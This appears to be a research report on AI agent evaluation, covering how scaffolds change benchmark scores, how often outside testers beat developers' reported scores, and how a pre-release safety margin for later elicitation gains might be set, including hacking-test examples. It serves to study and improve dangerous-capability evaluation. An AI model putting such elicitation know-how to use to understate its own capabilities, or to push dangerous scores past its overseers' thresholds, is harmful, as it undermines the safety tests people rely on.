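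Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models on eight benchmarks and concluded that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. They first predicted each score, on the log-odds scale, from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity to these predictors improved the prediction more than adding the model's. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

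Including cost probably makes this comparison understate the effect of the model. Stronger models tend to cost more, so the cost of a run already accounts for part of the difference between them. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), Hardy and co-authors analysed a larger set of HAL results without using cost. Their data covered nearly 30,000 runs, 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They put the odds that models varied more than scaffolds at about even.

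The scaffold did affect which tasks a model solved. Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% chance that success on particular tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models, even where average scores were similar. They also estimated how well the ranking of models in one scaffold predicts their ranking in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, they got 0.85 for CORE-Bench but only 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The second estimate is based on little data, and the true value could be anywhere from near 0 to 0.58. Adding more tasks would barely improve the prediction, because it would not show how the models do in other scaffolds.

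Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold. That gain is small compared with HAL's swings, but it is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models on the standard scaffold. Some of it may not reflect better coding, because the benchmark has broken tasks and some scaffolds let a model look up published fixes.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment to remove such uncertainties. They chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and ran each twice, in three scaffolds, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal scaffold could not retry after a failed tool call or condense a long history. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state.

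| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |

All three models improved at each step, which makes the effect of the scaffold fairly convincing. Within any one scaffold, the models differed by 2.5 to 5 points, which is small enough to be mostly chance. Zhang and colleagues stress that the ranking of two models changed between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. If the three models were equally good, chance would produce four or five such changes.

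### The GAIA experiment

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Jason Starace, an independent researcher, published his hypotheses and plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting data, so he could not choose the comparisons afterwards. He gave five models 139 questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds:

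- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
- A scaffold with three roles, in which the model plans the work, carries it out and reviews it.
- A scaffold in which the model first writes a plan without using any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault made some requests to Anthropic's models fail, mostly in the second and third scaffolds, so Starace calculated the results with and without the affected runs.

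| Model | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The headline gap of 28 points is for Opus 4.7, which scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold on the harder questions, with faulty runs left out. Leaving them out is reasonable because the model did not cause the failures, but if those runs were on harder questions than average, it inflates the scores of the affected scaffolds. Counting them as wrong halves the gap to 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22.

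No scaffold was best for every model. Writing a plan first gave Gemini its best result on the harder questions, at 86%, and Haiku its worst on the easier ones, at 23%. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so its results mix the effect of the tools with the effect of the loop. Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off to control costs. The gaps might have been different if the models could have planned privately before acting.

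### Small effects

METR uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its time-horizon estimates. Triframe asks the model for advice before each action, generates several possible actions and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest. People often suspect that METR would get higher estimates with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have spent years improving. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

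Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled its tasks many times to see how often each scaffold would score higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably better. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. Earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

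These results do not rule out a moderate effect, because time-horizon estimates have wide margins of error. METR also thought its versions of the products were still rough, and that adding a prompt telling the agent not to give up early might help moderately.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a much larger comparison by Lin Shi, Haowei Lin and many others, also found that the choice of scaffold affected scores less than the choice of model. It tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran both in Terminus-2, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and in its developer's own product. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the best and worst models were 45 points apart, while the best and worst scaffolds were 9 points apart.

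The 9 points are an average over all kinds of benchmarks, and the gap can be wider on difficult tasks. Shi and colleagues picked 82 hard tasks, called Harbor-Index, and ran nine models on them once in each of two scaffolds. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a difference of seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 4.8 points from its developer's product, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.4. The other six models had no product of their own in the study, so they ran in Claude Code instead, and their scores changed by at most 2.4 points, or two tasks, in either direction. With one run per task, a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence of a real effect.

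*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest effects. It tested nine models in five scaffolds on 150 tasks that involved sorting scattered records, such as meeting notes, into the right folders. Averaged over the models, no scaffold raised or lowered the score by more than 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, while the best and worst models were 27.2 points apart. For seven of the nine models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by at most 2.3 points. The widest gap was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

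Ou and colleagues also measured noise by running GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex three times with identical settings. The average scores differed by at most 0.4 points, though the score on a typical task changed by 5.9 points between runs. If the tasks varied independently, that much variation per task would produce a gap of about one point between the best and worst of five equally good scaffolds. Most of the differences they found are therefore only slightly larger than chance would produce.

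The way a scaffold presents its tools can change a model's score. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested agents on 420 office tasks, such as setting an out-of-office message for a particular manager. In one version the agent saw the full description of every tool, and in the other it had to search for the tools it needed. Searching gave the higher score in 30 of 50 pairings of model and scaffold, the lower score in 19 and the same score in one. A team that tested only one version would therefore sometimes have chosen the worse one for its model.

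### Why the studies disagree

A scaffold looks much better if the one it replaces is bad. HAL's general scaffold was poorly suited to fixing software, while SWE-agent was designed for it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this baseline, and that many scaffolds would have looked impressive next to one without tools. METR's scaffolds, by contrast, were already good at METR's tasks. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about half of the average gain came from adding basic features to a deliberately minimal scaffold.

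Long tasks probably make a bad scaffold hurt scores more, without creating a large difference between two good ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds matter most on long tasks, where lost information and uncorrected errors build up. The small effects in InfoOrgBench fit this, since sorting 36 to 60 records into folders gives a scaffold few chances to go wrong. Opus 4.7's gap on GAIA also grew from 3 points on the easier questions to 28 on the harder ones. But METR's tasks can take a skilled person hours, and its scaffolds still did about as well as the coding products.

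A third possible cause is that developers train models to work in their own products. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust both together, which outsiders cannot copy. Opus 4.5's 36-point gain from Claude Code on the original CORE-Bench fits this idea, as do the gains of the three strongest models on Harbor-Index. But GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.5 to 2.3 points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in the other four scaffolds in InfoOrgBench, and neither Claude Code nor Codex helped in METR's test.

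METR suggests that training a model with a product might not help in a test because people usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex and check on their progress, whereas METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work, although no user was present. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed its own four-step plan to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version that might use Codex much better, but it doubted that the time horizon would more than double.

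Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers choose models and summarise results. Zhang and colleagues report that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models, while Shi and colleagues report that the range across models was 5.2 times the range across scaffolds. The first ratio uses variances, which are squared, so it makes the difference look larger than a ratio of ranges from the same scores would. The table compares three studies on the same basis, using averages calculated from their published scores.

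| Study | Models | Average range across scaffolds for one model | Average range across models in one scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three of similar strength | 10.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Shi and colleagues, Harbor-Index | Nine of very different strength | 2.6 points | 21 points |
| Ou and colleagues | Nine of very different strength | 2.3 points | 27 points |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models of similar capability. Adding one small, weak model to their experiment would probably have reversed their conclusion without changing the effect of any scaffold. The share of variation that scaffolds explain is therefore a poor measure of how far one model's score could rise. A better measure is the range of a single model's scores across scaffolds, which was 10 points in one study and under 3 in the other two.

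That range is biased upward, because the best of several noisy scores will be higher than the worst even if the scaffolds perform equally well. Averages can understate the effect, since a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another may appear to do nothing. In InfoOrgBench, every scaffold's average effect was below one point, even though changing the scaffold moved Haiku 4.5's score by 5.3 points.

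### Do the effects shrink as models improve?

*Lita* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) proposed an "Agent Complexity Law", which holds that the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds shrinks as models improve and eventually becomes negligible. If this were true, a simple scaffold would be enough to test the strongest models, and outside teams would have little to gain from a more elaborate one.

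Their evidence comes from two coding benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, they compared OpenHands, an elaborate open-source scaffold, with three simpler ones. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. Lita, their own scaffold, has a small set of general tools, and Lita-mini has only a terminal.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Lita | Lita-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
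| GPT-4.1 | 48.6% | 39.6% | 35.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 55.2% |

The best support for the law comes from mini-SWE-agent, whose gap to OpenHands narrows from 9 points with GPT-4.1 to almost nothing with Opus 4. Lita's gap shrinks from 13 points to 5, then stays at 5 to 6 for all three Claude models. Lita-mini's gap is wider with Opus 4 than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two weaker models are both from OpenAI and the three stronger ones are all from Anthropic, so a difference between the companies' models could look like an effect of strength.

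Part of the trend comes from how Dai and colleagues measured it. They divided each gap by the score in the more elaborate scaffold, so the same gap counts for less as scores rise. Lita-mini trailed OpenHands by 10.2 points with two models, but by their measure the gap was 46% for GPT-4.1 mini and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The other benchmark, Polyglot, contains coding exercises in several programming languages. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 97.8% of them with Lita and 96.0% with OpenHands, while the older GPT-4o solved 45.8% and 41.2%. The gap between scaffolds was therefore 4.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 failed 45% fewer exercises with Lita than with OpenHands, compared with 8% fewer for GPT-4o, so by that measure the scaffold mattered more to the stronger model. Sonnet 4's scores are too close to 100% to allow a large gap in points, and it failed too few exercises for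 the 45% figure to be reliable.

Starace tested a similar prediction on GAIA, that the most capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The Claude models fit the prediction on the easier questions, where the score gap between scaffolds fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 had small gaps at both levels, so strong models differ in how sensitive they are to the scaffold.

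Harbor-Index goes against the law, since its three strongest models gained the most from changing scaffolds. Two things weaken this evidence. The score of a model that solves 5% of tasks can't drop much, and only the three strongest models ran in products built for them. InfoOrgBench supports the law, since the two models most sensitive to the scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, were also the two weakest.

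The gap between scaffolds therefore often closes on tasks that a model can already do, then opens again on harder ones. Dai and colleagues mostly saw the gap close, because their strongest models had solved nearly all of the tasks in one of their two benchmarks. The most direct counterexample to the idea that the gap always closes for strong models came a year later, when GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest released model, gained at least 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of scaffold. A simple scaffold may be enough for a strong model on familiar coding tasks, but evaluators have no good reason to assume it is enough on the difficult tasks where they most need to know the model's limits.

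## How often does an outside score exceed the developer's?

Answering this requires knowing how many developer-reported scores outsiders have tried to beat and how many of those attempts failed. The most relevant studies instead measured how closely independent testers reproduce developers' scores, how many scores have a second source, or how far academic papers lag behind the newest models.

### Independent reruns on GPQA Diamond

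Epoch AI compared its scores with published ones on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Seven of the developers had published their own score for that model, and for Mistral's model Epoch used a third party's score that Mistral endorsed.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
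|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |

Epoch's score was higher than the developer's in only one of seven comparisons, for DeepSeek R1, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The developers' scores were 1.1 points higher on average. If each developer's score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be above it about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so its test could detect only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more.

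Epoch was trying to reproduce developers' scores, not to get the highest score it could. Its comparison shows that developers reported their results accurately on this benchmark, but not whether they got the highest scores their models could reach, because a developer and an independent tester who both use a plain setup will get the same low score. For example, Project Zero exactly reproduced Meta's low memory corruption score for GPT-4 Turbo before raising it with Naptime.

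GPQA also leaves less room for better elicitation than many tests do, since a model can answer a multiple-choice question without tools or a long series of actions. The result may not apply to hacking or software tasks.

### When the outside score is lower

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3 and said it had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Other leading models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own test of the released model on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025). The model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025).

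A TechCrunch article reprinted by BusinessGhana gives three possible reasons the scores differed. OpenAI may have allowed the model more computation. The two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. Finally, OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it had demonstrated. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use.

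The different problems probably do not explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and nothing else would score 15.5%, still well above 10%. The change of model matters more, because Epoch and OpenAI were not testing the same weights. Epoch's result shows that customers could not get the advertised performance, but it does not show that OpenAI's original score was wrong.

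OpenAI's connection to the benchmark is another reason to treat the 25% with care. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, and that Epoch had not been clear enough about this. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch kept a separate set private so it could still test models independently.

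The same change of model lowered o3's scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that ARC Prize tested the December version and later the released one, which did significantly worse. Because the same organisation tested both versions, a difference between testers cannot explain the drop.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within NIST, has compared its own results with those of two Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek's published results made its V4 Pro model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, and the disagreement came mostly from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had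 not reported, including a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it did not select them to make the model look weak.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result. CAISI reproduced the developer's scores on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics contest. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. A developer can therefore report accurate scores and still overstate how capable its model is.

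CAISI's work also shows how easily an outsider can get too low a score. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. The difference can be small, as with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 79% in CAISI's simple scaffold, compared with a published 80.8%.

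### How many scores have two sources?

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, drawn from leaderboards, testing software and contributions by other researchers. Of the 49,865 different pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. Only 180 had scores from both the developer and an outsider.

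Most pairings have no developer-reported score for an outsider to exceed. The share of pairings for which the developer was the only source of scores was highest on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%.

Different organisations often report different scores for the same model. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or 5 points on a percentage scale. They do not say which organisation scored the model higher, and the organisations that disagreed may all have been outsiders. For example, GPT-5's score on a set of 500 maths problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

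Some of the disagreements may not be real. In the largest example given, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a general-knowledge test and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. A manual check also found that the software used to match benchmark names across sources was right only 77% of the time, and the 5% threshold does not account for chance variation.

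For the 180 pairings with both developer and outside reports, readers usually cannot tell why the scores differ. Reuel and colleagues checked whether the reports gave two basic settings, the randomness of the model's output and the maximum length of its answer. The developers' reports gave neither, and the outside reports gave 16.6% of this information on average.

The collection omits any result that nobody contributed or that the software did not pick up, so the true number of scores with two sources is probably higher than 180.

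### What the "publication elicitation gap" measures

*Frontier Lag*, a much larger audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, used a language model to sort 112,303 records of academic papers and found 18,574 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of 4,766 of them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* gives that smaller number as the size of the whole audit.

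Gringras and Salahshoor define the publication elicitation gap as the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and the systems that a reader today would take it to be about. They divide it into three parts:

- The tested model may be older than the best one available at the time.
- It may be a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available.
- The paper may not say how the researchers set the model up, such as whether it could use tools.

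The study's main measurement covers only the age and strength of the model. For each paper, the researchers subtracted the best tested model's score from that of the best model available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap among 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, somewhat more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In 9% of the papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or an older model.

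The size of the gap depends partly on an assumption about testing dates. Most papers do not give a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed it was 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may choose newer models, which may explain part of this smaller gap.

None of this measures how much more a better setup would have got from the same model. A paper that tested GPT-4o mini as skilfully as possible would still show a large gap if a stronger model was available. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". In one of their examples, several weaknesses in a test together leave only 12% of a leading model's ability visible. But four of the factors in that calculation also change the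 model, so the 12% does not estimate under-elicitation either.

The audit is more useful as evidence about reporting. Of the papers with full text that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Anyone who later got a higher score from the same model would often be unable to tell whether the gain came from a better method or from turning on reasoning.

### The known episodes

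The table lists the main cases in which one test got a higher score from a model than another test. It gives the lower score first, although METR published its higher RE-Bench score before Anthropic published the lower one. The months run approximately from the model's release to the higher score. "Verified" means that someone outside the team that built the better setup ran it or checked the result.

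| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Months after release | Same tasks? | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, GSM8K | 15.6% (Google) | 46.9% (Google) | unclear | yes | similar gain by another team |
| GPT-4, MedQA | 81.4% (Microsoft) | 90.2% (Microsoft) | 8 | yes | no |
| GPT-4, MMLU | 86.4% (OpenAI) | 90.1% (Microsoft) | 9 | yes | no |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench | 1.31% (SWE-agent team) | 12.47% (SWE-agent team) | 5 | yes | no |
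| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.05 (Meta) | 1.00 (Project Zero) | 7 | yes | no |
| GPT-4o, ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (ARC Prize) | 43% (Greenblatt) | 1 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 51% (Palisade) | 93% (Palisade) | 4 | yes | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), RE-Bench | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | under 1 | yes, but scoring may differ | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMO 2025 | 31.6% (MathArena) | 85.7% (Huang and Yang) | 4 | yes | no |
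| Gemini 2.5 Pro, IMC 2025 | 57.7% (MathArena) | 94.5% (Huang and Yang's code) | 5 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | 42% (CORE-Bench team) | 78% (Anthropic researcher) | under 1 | yes | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% (ARC Prize) | 54% (Poetiq) | 1 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.2, ARC-AGI-2 | 54% (ARC Prize) | 72.9% (Land) | 2 | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% (ARC Prize) | 100% (Nvidia) | unclear | no | no |
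| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% (ARC Prize) | 99.9% (OpenAI's memory features) | 0 | yes | yes |

The model's developer published the lower score in only two of the 15 cases, MMLU and RE-Bench, and the RE-Bench gap may come from a different way of counting attempts. Someone else measured the lower score in the other 13, so those gains do not show a developer underestimating its own model.

The table shows that large gains can be real. Six cases used the same tasks and had an independent check, with gains of 19 to 38 points. But four of the six involve ARC-AGI puzzles, and in the CORE-Bench and Astra cases the higher score came from the developer's side.

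All the gains with a clear date came within nine months of the model's release. Further gains may still be possible, but by then a stronger model is usually available and few teams keep working on the old one.

### Why the episodes do not give a rate

The table doesn't show how often outsiders exceed a developer's score, because it lists successes but not the number of attempts. Fifteen successes would be a rate of 50% if outsiders had made 30 serious attempts to raise a score, but 1% if they had made 1,500.

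Researchers rarely publish failed attempts to exceed a developer's score, which makes gains look more common than they are. METR's report that Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference is an exception. Some successes also go unreported, since a criminal who got a model to hack more effectively would not announce it.

The record has the largest gaps on hacking and AI research, where the stakes are highest. Only three of the 15 cases involve either, and none of those three had an independent check. Developers keep many of their dangerous-capability tests private to stop the answers from leaking, so outsiders cannot run them with a better scaffold. Some developers publish no results from such tests. Z.ai, for example, reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2.

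Limited access to the model is another obstacle. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. An outside team limited to the public versions might therefore get a lower score even with a better scaffold.

### What a proper count would need

The count would have to start with a saved copy of the scores each developer published on release day, because those scores can change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI altered figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours. A score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in one afternoon and later rose to 83%. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft OpenAI gave to reporters and 99.99% in the live post. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal because it always checks results before publication.

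To estimate how often outside scores exceed developers' scores, researchers would have to choose which scores to test before knowing which were easy to beat, as CAISI did with its benchmarks. A random sample would be best. If outsiders could beat 10% of developers' scores, testing a random sample of 100 would give an estimate within about 6 percentage points of that rate.

To estimate how often outside scores exceed developers' scores, researchers would have to spend the same amount of effort on each score in a sample, such as two engineers for a month, and report every failure. They would also need the developer's exact model version, tasks, scoring rule, number of attempts and budget. Developers do not publish most of these details. The final comparison should use tasks the outside team had not seen, with enough runs to rule out a lucky result. For dangerous abilities, developers would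 have to give the team access to the private tests and to versions of the model that do not refuse.

Someone could do a smaller count with the 180 pairings from Reuel and colleagues that have both a developer's score and an outside one, to see how often the outside score is higher. This would mostly count reruns like Epoch's, because few of the outsiders were trying to get the best score possible.

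## How much should a pre-release estimate allow for later gains?

A developer tests a model for a few weeks before release, with the scaffolds and budgets then available. People may then use the model for years, with better tools. Unless the model cheated or had memorised answers, its pre-release score is a lower bound on its ability. To call the model safe, the developer needs to estimate the highest score a capable outsider is likely to reach before the developer tests the model again or withdraws it.

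Past gains are evidence of how far a model's score might rise after release. If outsiders raised scores on similar tests by a certain amount, the developer can add that amount to its own score and see whether the total reaches the level it considers dangerous. Safety testers call the distance they keep between a measured score and that level the safety margin.

### A worked example

Suppose a new model solves 30% of the tasks on a hacking test, and its developer has decided that 50% would be concerning. The developer can apply a past gain to this score by treating it as a multiplier on the odds of success, which are 3 to 7 at 30% and even at 50%. The model reaches the concern level if better elicitation multiplies its odds by 7/3, or about 2.3, which is a gain of 0.85 in log-odds.

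METR's scaffolds took GPT-4 from 30% to 38%, multiplying its odds of success by 1.4. The same multiplier would take the new model to 38%, well below 50%. On Meta's corrected memory tests, with equal attempts, Project Zero's Naptime took GPT-4 Turbo from 32% to 55%, multiplying its odds by 2.6. That would take the new model to 53%. So the model passes if its developer relies on METR's result but fails if it relies on Project Zero's.

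Other past cases spread the estimate much more widely:

| Past case | Scores | Gain in log-odds | Upper estimate for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime, memory tests, 1 attempt | 26% to 32% | 0.29 | 36% |
| GPT-4, METR's tasks | 30% to 38% | 0.36 | 38% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt, MMLU | 86.4% to 90.1% | 0.36 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, rebuilt CORE-Bench | 82.1% to 89.7% | 0.64 | 45% |
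| GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime, memory tests, 20 attempts | 32% to 55% | 0.95 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original CORE-Bench | 42% to 78% | 1.59 | 68% |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 51% to 93% | 2.55 | 85% |

Naptime appears twice because its gain depended on the number of attempts. Which row to use depends on whether an attacker could try 20 times and recognise a success. Opus 4.5 also appears twice, with the same two scaffolds each time. The larger gain comes from the version of CORE-Bench that had faulty tasks, so the smaller one is the better guide.

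The right allowance also depends on how well the developer tested the model. Meta's prompt allowed no tools and no reasoning, so Naptime could add a lot, whereas METR's simplest agent could already run commands. A developer that tested with good tools, many attempts and a large budget already has most of what Naptime provided, so adding 0.95 would count it twice. One that relied on a single prompt should probably add at least 0.95.

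Reversing the calculation gives the pre-release score at which the developer should start to worry. If the concern level is 50%, that score is 41% using METR's gain and 28% using Naptime's.

A pre-release estimate should also allow for chance. If the test had only 40 tasks, a score of 30% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the model's true rate could be as high as 44%. Even METR's small gain would raise that to 53%. A developer with a short test therefore needs a wider margin, or more tasks, before allowing for gains from better elicitation.

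The choice of scale matters little here, because the new model's 30% is close to the 32% at which Naptime's gain began. The estimate is between 52% and 54% whether the developer applies that gain as percentage points, a ratio, a share of failures removed or a change in log-odds. For a model that scored 5%, the same four methods give 28%, 9%, 37% and 12%. Careful arithmetic can't make up for using a past case that started from a very different score.

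### Why a past gain may not carry over

A gain on one test is weak evidence about the gain on another. With Naptime and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo gained 80 points on Meta's buffer overflow tests and 23 on the corrected memory tests. Using either result to predict the other would have given a badly wrong estimate, even though the model, scaffold and benchmark developer were the same.

The known cases are mostly successes, so their average gain is higher than a typical team would get. This bias matters less for safety than for other purposes, because if a hundred groups try to misuse a model, the danger depends mainly on the most successful one. A developer therefore has some reason to look at the largest gains. But it still has to consider whether its model resembles the ones that showed those gains, because many models may have had little capability left to uncover.

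A higher score does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous, as Project Zero's perfect score on the buffer overflow tests showed. If the 50% level in the example came from a test like that, crossing it would be weak evidence about real attacks. The margin is less useful when the test is a poor predictor of harm, so improving the test may be a better use of time than refining the margin. Some developers also set the concern level below the point where they expect real harm. Adding an allowance to the score as well would then make the test stricter than they intended.

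A developer that always allowed for a gain as large as GPT-4o's on InterCode-CTF would have to treat any model that scored above 7% as if it had reached 50%. It would restrict many harmless models, and its staff would soon stop taking warnings about risky models seriously.

### Early attempts to set a margin

METR proposed a margin of this kind in 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether models could act dangerously on their own. METR wanted the margin to cover improvements that the developer might make before the next round of tests, or that malicious or reckless outsiders might make, particularly if they stole the weights. It ran its GPT-4 experiment to estimate how large the margin should be. METR published the protocol and its testing tools as version 0.1, which it called a beta and its current best guess.

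The experiment supports different margins for models at different stages of development. OpenAI's further training took GPT-4 from 5% to 30% on METR's tasks, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds. The same gain would take the model in the worked example from 30% to 78%. An allowance that large makes sense for a model that has had little training in following instructions or using tools, such as a raw model stolen halfway through development. For a model that its developer has already trained well, METR's 0.36 is a better guide.

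A few months earlier, Davidson and colleagues had suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures that start at a lower level of ability than the one considered hazardous. They suggested it because many people could add improvements. They cited an estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations can afford. Fine-tuning typically costs under 1% of the original training, and sometimes under 0.01%, so fine-tuning a model of that size would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000.

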